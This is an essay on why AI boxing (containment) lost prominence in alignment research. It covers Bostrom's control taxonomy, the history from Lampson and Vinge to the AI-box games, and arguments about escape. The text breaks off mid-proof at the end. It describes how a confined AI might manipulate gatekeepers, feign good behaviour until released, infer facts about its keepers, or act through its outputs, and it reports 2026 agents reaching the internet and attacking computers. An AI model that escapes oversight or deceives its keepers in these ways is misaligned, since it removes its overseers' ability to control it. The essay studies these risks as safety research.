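# Why AI boxing fell out of favour in alignment research, and whether limits on capability were dismissed with it

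## What an AI box is, and how it differs from other limits on a system

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence in isolation, so that it can act on the world only through a few restricted channels. Writers also call it containment or confinement. In the simplest version, the system runs on a computer with no network connection and no robotic equipment. It exchanges text with one person, the gatekeeper, who can release it.

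The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), divides boxing into physical and informational containment. Physical containment removes the system's means of moving things and surrounds the machine with a metal mesh to block radio signals. Informational containment restricts what may leave the box. It might begin by denying network access, then allow only plain text, then only a single yes or no per question. A box that let nothing out would make the system useless. Bostrom adds that nobody could even study such a system without breaching the containment, since whatever an observer learns about it is information that has left the box.

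The worry behind boxing is that a system may have goals that differ from ours and be more capable than the people who check its work. An essay on Bostrom's book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), begins with a buyer who has no time to look at houses and hires an agent. The agent wants the fee and will never live in the house, and the buyer doesn't know how many houses he really visited. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, and their remedies include paying company managers in shares or putting a board over them. Bostrom's "control problem" is the same problem with a machine as the agent, and he argues that it needs new remedies.

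Bostrom holds that the link between intelligence and final goals is very loose, so an intelligent system's goals may differ from its makers'. He also holds that a wide range of goals give a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) cites Steve Omohundro's example of a machine whose only goal is to play good chess, and which hoards the world's resources to play it better. Bostrom argues that testing a system first does not settle whether it is safe, because a good enough planner has reason to behave well until its keepers let it out. A box is appealing because, if it holds, it contains the system whatever its goals are.

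Suppose a laboratory wants an AI that designs proteins, such as an enzyme that breaks down plastic. Its engineers have a general system that is very capable in chemistry, but also in software, economics and psychology, and nobody is sure what its goals are. The laboratory could restrain it in several ways.

### Bostrom's division of control methods

Bostrom sorts the options into capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Each category includes four methods, shown here as the laboratory might use them.

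| Heading | Method | In the protein laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | The system runs off all networks, and one chemist receives its designs as text. |
| Capability control | Incentive methods | The system earns something it values for each good design and loses it for misconduct. |
| Capability control | Stunting | Engineers give the system a slow computer, little memory or a narrow body of data. |
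| Capability control | Tripwires | A fake network port shuts the machine down if the system tries to use it. |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Engineers write in a rule: never design a protein that harms a person. |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | The system wants to finish today's design with the computer it has, and wants nothing further. |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | The system works out what its makers would want after long reflection, and pursues that. |
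| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Engineers start from a copy of a decent biochemist's mind and make it more intelligent. |

Incentive methods don't fit neatly in the list, and the IEET essay remarks that they seem to overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom's everyday example is a charitable foundation, which obeys the law whatever its board privately wants, because otherwise the state will fine it or close it. For a machine he imagines reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that the system values for their own sake and that its keepers can destroy. The first token gives the system 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that cooperation keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1 per cent, and that rebellion raises it to at least 2 per cent. A cooperating system can then expect more than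 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, of the satisfaction still open to it. A rebelling system that gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails can expect at most 98 per cent. Cooperation is therefore the better choice, though possibly by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and only if the system trusts its keepers to deliver the rewards. The keepers must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one, which was part of the original doubt.

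Tripwires can monitor a system's behaviour, abilities or internal processes. An ability tripwire for the protein designer might be a weekly programming test, with the system paused if its score jumps. Bostrom warns that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on after a token change.

The motivation methods also have problems. Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), points out that a powerful robot might comply by putting everyone into an artificial coma. Domesticity works only if the machine's idea of a small effect on the world matches ours. Indirect normativity depends on getting the procedure for choosing values exactly right. The results of augmentation depend on the mind being augmented. Danaher would welcome a superintelligent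 Florence Nightingale far more than a superintelligent Hitler, and he adds that the process might corrupt even a good mind.

Bostrom thinks these methods can be combined, and that boxing and domesticity suit each other especially well, since the box confines a system whose goal keeps it from trying to get out.

### Access limits and capability limits

"Capability control" covers two kinds of restriction that need separate names, if only because people can otherwise apply a judgement about one to the other. An access limit restricts what a system can reach, such as networks, tools or people, and boxing is its strictest form. A capability limit restricts what a system could do even with full access. It may restrict the system's knowledge, its range of tasks, or how hard it optimises, meaning how far it goes on searching for a better result once it has a good one. Incentives and tripwires are,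 strictly speaking, neither, because they attach consequences to how a system uses its reach and abilities without restricting either.

A restriction is an access limit if removing it would be enough to make the system dangerous, and a capability limit if the system would become dangerous only after more training or a redesign. Both can be equally effective while they hold. A safe-breaker in a prison cell and a man who has never learned to open a safe are equally harmless to a bank tonight, but the safe-breaker would become a threat as soon as the cell was unlocked.

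The test divides limits differently from Bostrom's list. Slow hardware is better seen as a limit on access to computing power, because the program would regain its full powers if someone copied it to a fast machine. Bostrom counts it as stunting, which sounds like a limit on capability.

Restricting information is harder to classify, and the IEET essay notes that this part of stunting overlaps with informational containment. The classification depends largely on whether the restriction applies during training or afterwards. Engineers might train a system on everything and then show it only chemistry files, in which case it keeps its other knowledge. Or they might train it only on chemistry. If both systems then gained access to the missing information, the fully trained one would be dangerous immediately, while the other would have to read first. How long that takes depends on how quickly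 it learns, so the distinction is a matter of degree. Missing knowledge is a real capability limit if the system would need a year to acquire it, but barely a limit if it would need only an hour.

### The protein designer under three restrictions

**Sealed off from networks.** The laboratory keeps its general system as it is and cuts every connection. While the seal holds, the system cannot copy itself to other machines, buy anything or write to anyone outside the building. Two risks remain in full. A system that understands people may be able to persuade the chemist to help it. The protein designs must also leave the box, since the laboratory built the system to produce them, and a chemist looking at a new sequence may not be able to tell everything the molecule would do. On the test, this is clearly an access limit, because the system has kept all its abilities and safety depends on nobody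 reconnecting it.

**Trained without knowledge of people and computers.** Suppose the engineers build a system with the same general reasoning power but remove psychology, politics, software and networks from its training data. It has not learned how to persuade a gatekeeper or use a network, so if someone connected it to one, its keepers would have some time to notice and disconnect it. But it might be able to work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. Bostrom considers almost this case, a system loaded only with facts about peptide chemistry, and doubts that the gap would last if the system were superintelligent. The risk from the product hardly changes, because the system still has its knowledge of proteins, including poisonous ones.

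The last version is built for one task and has no general reasoner. The program takes a description of what a protein should do, returns a sequence, and can do nothing else. Connecting it to the internet would change nothing, because it can't use a network and forms no plans that would need one. It can't persuade the chemist of anything either. This is the clearest form of capability limit, and it need not make the program any worse at its job. Bostrom imagines a machine confined to formal mathematics that could instantly solve problems that would take the whole profession a century, and a protein designer might likewise outdo every living chemist at designing proteins while being unable to do anything else.

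The program could still return a harmful protein, either by mistake or because a malicious user asked for one. Someone could also connect it to a larger system that does make plans, and then the larger system is the one to test. Because the program only designs proteins, the laboratory also loses the help a general system might have given with its software and grant applications.

None of the three restrictions rules out the harmful product. To deal with it, the laboratory would have to control who may use the designer and screen the designs before anyone makes them, which would limit people as much as the machine. The laboratory could also combine the restrictions, for example by putting its single-task program in a sealed room.

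### The oracle, a hard case

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Armstrong describes oracles as confined AIs. He judges them strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people may be manipulated or come to depend on the answers.

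It is hard to say what kind of limit applies to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Barrett and Baum class it as a form of confinement, alongside the disconnected machine. Bostrom treats it as an example of domesticity, which is a motivation method, but says that all the usual boxing methods apply to it as well, so it falls on both sides of his division.

The reason, I think, is missing from the label: it gives the behaviour and leaves out the cause.

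A system may do nothing but answer questions because a text channel is its only connection to the outside world, which is an access limit. It may also be built for one kind of question and unable to do anything else, which is a capability limit. Or it may be free to do more but have goals that don't lead it to. If all three systems were given a network connection, the first would be dangerous at once, the second would not, and the safety of the third would depend on whether its makers got its goals right.

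Bostrom reserves the word "oracle" for systems with superhuman ability across all subjects, and he combines several restrictions on them. His oracle might work from a stored snapshot of the internet, within a fixed number of computing steps, on one question loaded in advance, and then shut down. Most of these restrictions limit the system's resources and use without reducing its underlying ability. Bostrom notes that a user could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions for almost anything, or even for the source code of a system that acts on its own. A pocket calculator also only answers questions, but it cannot produce instructions for taking over a laboratory. Bostrom classes such narrow devices as tools rather than agents.

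A real design could combine the two kinds of limit. A laboratory could train its protein-design system only on questions about proteins, which is a capability limit, and let it reply only in amino acid sequences, which is an access limit. A successful argument against the reply format may not apply to the training.

### Limits on one system and limits on the field

All of these restrictions apply to a particular system. Slowing down AI research as a whole is a separate policy, run by different people. Barrett and Baum distinguish confinement, which is built into an AI's hardware or software, from research review boards, which are institutions that can forbid risky projects, move funds towards safer ones and set guidelines for publication. A board in one country may have no say over research in another, and it can miss secret projects. In their model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions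 all hold. Forbidding a project is meant to prevent one of these, that somebody builds an AI able to improve itself, while a box is meant to prevent another, that containment fails.

*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful group may then overtake the careful one with an unrestricted system. It compares these methods to slowing research down, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. It also allows that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restricted system might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help bring about a more stable situation.

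Limiting what a system can do and slowing research are different policies, even if their effects can be compared. A laboratory that builds a system only to design proteins has not slowed anyone down, and may well get its enzyme sooner than a rival that is still trying to make a general system safe. A government that halts all new research for five years leaves every existing system with the same abilities and network connections as before.

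## How containment was proposed, debated and sidelined

The word "confinement" comes from computer security, where it originally had nothing to do with AI. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, wanted people to be able to run programs they had no reason to trust. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has evidence and can ask for his money back, but if it secretly passes his data to its owner, he will generally never find out. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

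Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. He rejected it as "quite impractical". Even a harmless program has to read files and share a processor, and these dealings with the operating system can carry information out. The bill can too, because the program's owner must receive a copy. Lampson's alternative let a confined program use other programs if the customer trusted them or confined them too, and it let the customer control whatever might carry a signal. He doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A customer who could tolerate a small leak might do better to cap its rate, which would cost less than closing it.

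Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, whatever it was written to do, and boxing an AI appeals for the same reason. He also noted that confinement constrains a program while it runs and is not part of the program itself, which makes it an access limit. He could set aside the problem of bad output because a dissatisfied customer would have evidence of it. But a chemist who gets a new protein sequence from a boxed AI may have no such evidence, and Lampson's rules would let the sequence through because she is the customer.

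The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, later used this history to argue for starting work on AI safety early. MIRI (2014) cited covert channels, the unintended signal paths in Lampson's note, as a problem that people had studied successfully decades in advance.

### Good, Drexler and Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the question of controlling superhuman machines before Lampson did, but he did not propose a box. Good (1962) proposes that there should eventually be only one "futuristic oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good (1966), often dated to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and people would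 soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good therefore expected the machine to supply the method of control. That only helps if the machine is already cooperative, and a box is meant for a machine that may not be. An essay on Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually drop the proviso. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, which shows that Good wanted the machine built soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

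Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines more intelligent than themselves, then study their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. In a passage that satchlj quotes in a forum post, Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

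At that ratio, the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of its masters' time. The argument relies on this difference in speed, so it gives much less reason to worry about a system that thinks at its masters' pace. Vinge and Drexler may also have had different purposes in mind. Vinge imagined a prisoner with years to think, while Drexler wanted to get useful results out of a confined machine, and a box that held for a few months might be enough for that.

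### From a mailing list to the journals

In 2002 the dispute reached SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and other far-off technologies. Some members thought a gatekeeper could just refuse to open the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them with the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which he played the machine. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI, and he later founded LessWrong, the forum where much of the subsequent argument took place.

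Writers on LessWrong argued both for and against boxing. The forum's page of posts on the subject, *AI Boxing (Containment)*, lists three from 2010. Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you" described a threat that a boxed system might make to its gatekeeper. Paul Christiano wrote "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI", and Jacob Cannell proposed keeping AIs in simulated worlds.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a similar idea the same year, a "leakproof" singularity in which people would first restrict AI systems to virtual worlds and watch how they behaved. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy then tried to turn this into an engineering problem. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) defines an "AI confinement problem", reviews existing solutions and their shortcomings, and offers a protocol for a more secure environment. He claims only that the protocol might delay the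 harm while people benefited from the system. *The AI containment problem*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), similarly describes lasting confinement as unlikely and expresses hope that a protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

Yampolskiy was much less favourable to constraints in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), a paper with Joshua Fox that carries the Singularity Institute's name. They call it misguided to try to reduce the harm from AIs by constraining how they behave, and want a science of safety engineering that aims at what humans value. The two positions are compatible if confinement is a stopgap and good values are the long-term solution. But the phrase "constraining their behavior" is loose enough to cover confinement, a list of prohibitions, or a system that never acquired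 a dangerous skill.

Bostrom's 2014 book grouped boxing and stunting together as capability control, and academic papers on how to build a good box continued to appear until 2017. By 2015, Drexler had turned to a different kind of limit and was exploring how to restrict the information that specialised problem-solvers start with, receive and retain.

Boxing kept some prominent supporters. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent.

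### How products came to need access

Developers instead connected their models to the web, for reasons that had little to do with the debate. A language model is trained on text collected before a certain date, so it can't supply yesterday's election result or today's price for a flight, and a user who doubts an answer has no source to check. Web access addresses both problems. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search and read web pages. Its publication started a dispute among alignment researchers about whether the access was worth the risk. Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with internet search, in August 2022.

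ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could not search the web at first. It took in and produced only text, much like the plain-text channel in Bostrom's description of a box, except that the gatekeepers were millions of untrained users. Its output had an effect outside the chat only if a person acted on it. Users copied code into an editor, saw an error, and copied the error back. This was tedious, and OpenAI could improve the product by removing the person from the loop. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code, and use other companies' services for tasks such as ordering groceries.

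The agents of 2025 needed still more access. An agent that books a trip has to fill in forms and spend money. A coding agent has to read a project's files, run its tests and fetch other people's software, or a programmer must do this for it. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, Codex could not use the internet while it worked on a task. Within three weeks, OpenAI let users turn on internet access.

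None of this required anyone to decide that the case for boxing was wrong. Product teams didn't think of their systems as superintelligent, and each connection they added made the product more useful immediately. Lampson had met the same difficulty with far simpler programs. Total isolation is easy to state, but a program usually needs something from outside to do its work.

Weaker access limits survived. Developers commonly run coding agents in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, and have them ask permission before certain actions. These are ordinary computer security measures, and many of the people who rely on them have probably never read about AI boxing. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked outside computers, which made containment a practical matter again.

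### What the count of posts can tell

"Boxing fell out of favour" could mean that researchers wrote less about it, that fewer of them recommended it, or that developers stopped paying attention to it. The history of products supports the claim about developers, at least for strict isolation. As a rough measure of how much was written, the LessWrong tag page for boxing listed 90 posts in February 2026.

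| Year | Posts | Year | Posts | Year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3 | 2014 | 3 | 2020 | 3 |
| 2009 | 1 | 2015 | 3 | 2021 | 2 |
| 2010 | 3 | 2016 | 0 | 2022 | 23 |
| 2011 | 1 | 2017 | 1 | 2023 | 13 |
| 2012 | 1 | 2018 | 5 | 2024 | 10 |
| 2013 | 4 | 2019 | 8 | 2025 | 6 |

Discussion dipped around 2016 and then rose above its earlier level. More than half of the posts (52) date from 2022 or later. Posts peaked in 2022 at 23, but 19 of these appeared before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, so ChatGPT's success can't explain the peak.

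The count has several weaknesses. Tagging is voluntary, and the tag's description dates from September 2020, so readers probably tagged many older posts years later and may have missed others. They also used the tag loosely, applying it in one case to a 2019 question about human working memory. The numbers are so small that one prolific author can create an apparent trend. Armstrong wrote six of the eight posts from 2019, most of them about oracles, and a user called Tuxedage wrote three of the four from 2013, all reports on playing the AI-box game.

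The forum and interest in AI also grew. That growth alone could plausibly explain a rise from 8 tagged posts in 2019 to 23 in 2022. It does not explain the jump from 2 to 23 in a single year well, since the forum's total number of posts would have had to grow more than elevenfold. Boxing's share of the discussion may still have fallen after 2022, as the number of tagged posts shrank and AI became a bigger subject everywhere.

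The more serious problem with counting posts about boxing is that some argue against it. The count includes both "Another argument that you will let the AI out of the box", from April 2022, and "I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy", from that December.

Readers' votes are some indication of which ideas were welcome. The December post had eight points. Oliver Kuperman's February 2025 question about why containment wasn't the primary strategy for AI safety received one point and three comments. All six posts from 2025 had nine points in total. Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", a 2008 story in which humanity is in the position of the boxed intelligence, had 420 points.

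Votes are weak evidence too, because older posts have had longer to collect them and famous authors attract more. A post by Buck Shlegeris from August 2024 had 319 points, so the subject could still attract interest. But Shlegeris was asking whether catching AIs trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down, and a reader could find that question important without believing that any box would hold for long.

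Boxing seems to have had few advocates as a permanent solution for superintelligence, and this history does not show that many supporters later changed their minds. Yampolskiy presented it in 2011 as a means of delay, and the essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas expressed hope for a little more time. Attention to boxing rose and fell, and any influence it had on product design had largely gone by 2023.

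### The verdict in surveys

According to the description on LessWrong's tag page, people don't expect a box to hold an artificial general intelligence in the long term, chiefly because a superintelligence could persuade someone to release it, but boxing may still provide some safety while researchers develop a friendly AI. Nobody had revised the description by February 2026, although 55 of the 90 tagged posts are more recent than it.

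Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, states the consensus more strongly, writing that people generally agree that capability control methods are "at best temporary safety measures" for a superintelligence. He supports this with a single reference, which he also cites for Bostrom's division between capability control and motivational control. He may well be right about what researchers thought, but this doesn't show that they reached the view independently. Some of them may have taken it from the book that supplied the categories.

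Yampolskiy's examples of capability control are restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires. They don't include stunting or systems built for a narrow task, yet he applies his verdict to capability control as a whole. He also focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that whoever can control that can control anything simpler. He accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and safe, but he leaves the cases in between, which include most proposals for limiting capability, for later work.

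He rejects capability control without claiming that the alternative, value alignment, works. He calls it the most investigated approach, but his paper argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method. He holds that there is no partial safety where human survival is at stake. By that standard, a box that holds for two years has failed, and so has nearly every other safeguard anyone has proposed.

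In a more recent survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) divide the field into three layers, none of which is devoted to containment. Trustworthy AI covers reliability and resistance to attack, Responsible AI covers fairness, privacy and accountability, and Ecosystemic Safe AI covers value alignment, disinformation and misuse. They describe AI safety as typically resting on risk management and value alignment.

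That is a sign of how far the subject had moved from the centre of the field, but hardly a judgement on the old arguments. Chen and colleagues looked for papers with a substantial technical contribution and excluded short position pieces, and most of the work they cite is from the last four years. Much of the boxing debate took place in thought experiments, forum posts and conceptual papers from before 2018, so a search with those criteria would miss most of it, whichever side had been right.

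## The view that no box holds a sufficiently capable system

The surveys that call boxing temporary at best say little about why. The reasons lie scattered over some thirty years of talks, games, stories and papers, and they fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. A box is useful only if something comes out of it.
2. People act on what comes out.
3. A system far more capable than those people can predict their reactions, and can use this to influence what they do.
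4. A single failure may be irreversible.

If all four premises are true, a useful box still lets a sufficiently capable system act on the world through its keepers, and the keepers may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes. The argument applies only to systems far more capable than the people around them, so someone could accept every premise and still box a system that understands people no better than its keepers do.

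### What has to leave the box

The need for an output is hard to dispute. Chalmers had made Bostrom's point about sealed systems in 2010, as an objection to his own "leakproof" proposal. He argued that a box that leaked nothing would be impossible, or at least pointless, because people have no reason to run a system they can't observe.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) applies the same point to a message from space that turns out to contain an AI. It describes a hypothetical computer on the Moon that runs the message, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment at any moment. The paper argues that researchers would still have to talk to the AI, because otherwise they would gain nothing by running it.

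These arguments don't settle how much information has to leave the box. One yes-or-no answer can distinguish between two possibilities, and twenty can distinguish among about a million. A page of English text carries very roughly as much information as 3,000 such answers, so a keeper who replaces free conversation with a few yes-or-no questions greatly reduces what the system can communicate. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) proposes tightening restrictions as a system's intelligence increases. Under this proposal, keepers would stop holding two-way conversations with a system they don't trust once it passed some level of intelligence, and above a higher level they would treat even its log files and performance figures with great care.

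People also act on the output, or they would have no use for it. This is most worrying when they have to act before they can check it. A mathematician who receives a proof can run it through a proof-checking program, and then it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. But a chemist who receives a new protein sequence may have to make the molecule to find out what it does. *Interstellar communication* describes a harder case, a cure for cancer that arrives as blueprints for tiny machines nobody understands. Armstrong writes in *Risks and mitigation strategies* that even an oracle, a system that only answers questions, might give answers that are dangerous in themselves.

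Most of the dispute has been about influence, and about whether a determined person could simply refuse to open the box.

### The AI-box experiment

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list, begins with a dialogue that Yudkowsky expected his readers to recognise. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a more intelligent one would make its keepers want to release it. The first speaker cannot imagine anything that even a superhuman mind could say to change his decision. The second then offers to play the AI himself for money.

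Yudkowsky therefore meant the test to show only that people who feel certain they could never open the box may be wrong.

The two players talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to believe anything he liked. During the game he could argue, drop out of character or just keep refusing, as long as he went on talking. If the box stayed shut, the AI player paid him a small sum. The AI player could not offer him real money or other real rewards for opening it, but could claim invented achievements. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player could say he had supplied one, and within the game it counted as real.

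A member of the list objected that the person playing the AI might lie about following the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in a reply headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper had the final say on what counted as breaking the rules, and that the AI player had not won until the gatekeeper himself sent an email saying he had let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote down most of the rules after the first two games, as a suggested protocol for later players.

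Yudkowsky won both of those games. Nathan Russell released him in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean released him in July with $20 at stake. Both sides had agreed never to reveal what they said. When someone asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he thought people who read a transcript would decide that it wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had persuaded the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe that nothing could persuade them.

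In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that people later began to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could get out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, writing that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has revealed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

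Justin Corwin, another player, ran 26 games under different conditions. According to LessWrong, he approached his own subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. The page has no separate score for Corwin, only a statement that the two men got out on many occasions but not all, so it's unclear whether he won most of his games. Tuxedage had two wins and three losses, according to the titles of the player's three posts from 2013. A few players have been less secretive, and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, lists one game with a published log.

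### What the games can and cannot show

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". An anecdote can still be enough for his original purpose, because one honest counterexample refutes the claim that no words could ever make a firmly resolved person open the box. He also distinguished the experiment from ordinary role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance at all, that would also have answered the question.

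The games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky won three of his five, and even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. They weren't a random sample, because the first two had told him that boxing would work, while the later ones, in his judgement, were mainly curious.

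Yudkowsky's five AI-box games are too few to show whether higher stakes help a gatekeeper resist. He won both games played for $10 or $20 and only one of the three played for thousands. But if the stakes made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would still have been among the wins three times in ten.

The game could understate or overstate how easily a real AI would persuade someone to release it. A human played the AI, usually for a few hours and at human typing speed, and a superhuman system might do much better. But the early gatekeepers risked only the price of a lunch, and nobody would have died if they had given in. A gatekeeper might also release the AI because he found the argument interesting or thought a loss would teach other people to take the danger seriously. A real gatekeeper would have no comparable temptation. The rule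 about invented achievements also favours the AI player somewhat, because a real gatekeeper could accept the cure for cancer, wait for it to pass clinical trials and still keep the AI in the box.

Secrecy makes these doubts hard to settle, because nobody can check whether the winning arguments would have failed against a simple precaution, such as a rule that no single person can open the box. It does, however, stop readers from dismissing one argument and ignoring the others that might have worked on them.

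That precaution matters because the game tested a design in which one gatekeeper both talked to the system and could release it. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the computers and their outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another user, Arenamontanus, had passed on a colleague's comparison with prisons, where many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few talk their way out, because a jailer works within a system that checks his decisions and can punish him for disloyalty. Arenamontanus was unsure whether this would work against a superintelligence. He also pointed out that a system might achieve its goals without being released, if people build something it designed or follow advice that looks harmless.

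Requiring more people to approve a system's release makes release harder, but it doesn't remove the problem of the system's output, because ten officials may all approve, in good faith, a molecule that none of them understands.

*The AGI Containment Problem* reports that other players replicated Yudkowsky's result, and Chen and colleagues present the games as validating the concern about escape. "Replicated" is too strong, because the other players won under varying rules and mostly without transcripts. Researchers have since studied persuasion with proper controls, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments that randomly assigned people to a human or an AI persuader.

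### Thinking time and scarce information

The argument that a boxed system could influence its keepers never depended mainly on the AI-box games. Yudkowsky's dialogue already supposes a mind that thinks "both faster and better than a human", and the two advantages need separate arguments.

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters. A system with that advantage would have about 228 years to think during a two-hour conversation like those in the AI-box games. It would still have 83 days if it were a thousand times faster, but only 20 hours if it were ten times faster, which is less time than a human player could use to prepare over a night and a day. Vinge regarded speed as the weaker kind of superhumanity, since a stronger mind would also think thoughts that a fast human could not.

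But speed doesn't give the prisoner more information. If the keeper sends a reply every 30 seconds, the prisoner has seen only 240 of them after two hours. It can plan each sentence with great care, but it can't learn how the keeper reacts any faster than the keeper replies. The keepers can also remove most of the advantage of speed by limiting how much the machine computes. Bostrom's oracle works within a fixed number of computing steps, and a machine that stops between messages can't use that time to plan. Neither measure helps against a system that thinks better within the steps it has.

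Chalmers wanted to restrict what leaked into the simulated world as well as what leaked out. He hoped this would also weaken the system, since a system that knows nothing about human beings has little basis for manipulating them. Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) is the best-known argument against relying on such ignorance.

In the story, an unusually intelligent humanity receives a series of pictures from outside its universe, with long gaps between them. The senders are running humanity as a simulation, and they think far more slowly than the people in it. Over generations, people use the pictures to learn a good deal about the senders' world before the senders suspect anything. The senders had judged how much a picture reveals by how much they themselves would have noticed in it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam, which he claims would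 have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame of a falling apple.

The claim about the apple is more modest than it sounds, because Yudkowsky only says that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. The pictures could not confirm it. A webcam image with a thousand rows of pixels fixes the apple's position to about one part in a thousand, but the effects that distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's near the Earth's surface are smaller than one part in a billion. A more intelligent reasoner can use more of the evidence in the pictures, but it can't detect a difference that they don't record.

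This limits what the story supports. A system could not learn from three frames of an apple whether the gatekeeper has a sick daughter or a grudge against his employer. Many kinds of mind could have built the box, and the system would have to narrow them down from what it sees. But anything its keepers type is evidence about them, and the system can test its guesses by asking questions. A confined system with only three pictures may be nearly harmless, but it would be a mistake to assume it still is after a month of conversation.

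Developers of today's language models have already given up whatever protection a system's ignorance might offer, because they train the models on an enormous body of human writing, including psychology textbooks, novels and arguments about AI boxing. A system trained without that material could start out ignorant, though Yudkowsky's story lends some support to Bostrom's doubt that it would stay that way.

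The arguments from speed and inference make it plausible that a sufficiently superhuman mind could influence its keepers, but neither shows at what level of capability this begins. The conclusion also requires "far more capable" to include being better at understanding people. A system that outdoes every chemist at chemistry but is hopeless with people could be described as far more capable, but its skill at chemistry gives no reason to expect that it could influence its keepers.

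### A proof that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make an argument that does not depend on psychology. They suppose that somebody has written perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm, and ask whether a computer could determine which programs are safe to run. Their answer rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program and every input.

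Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and afterwards does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to its second part and harms people. If T never stops, the new program never gets that far. It is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
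4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its verdict on harm also reveals whether T stops on I.
5. T and I could have been anything, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm-checker.

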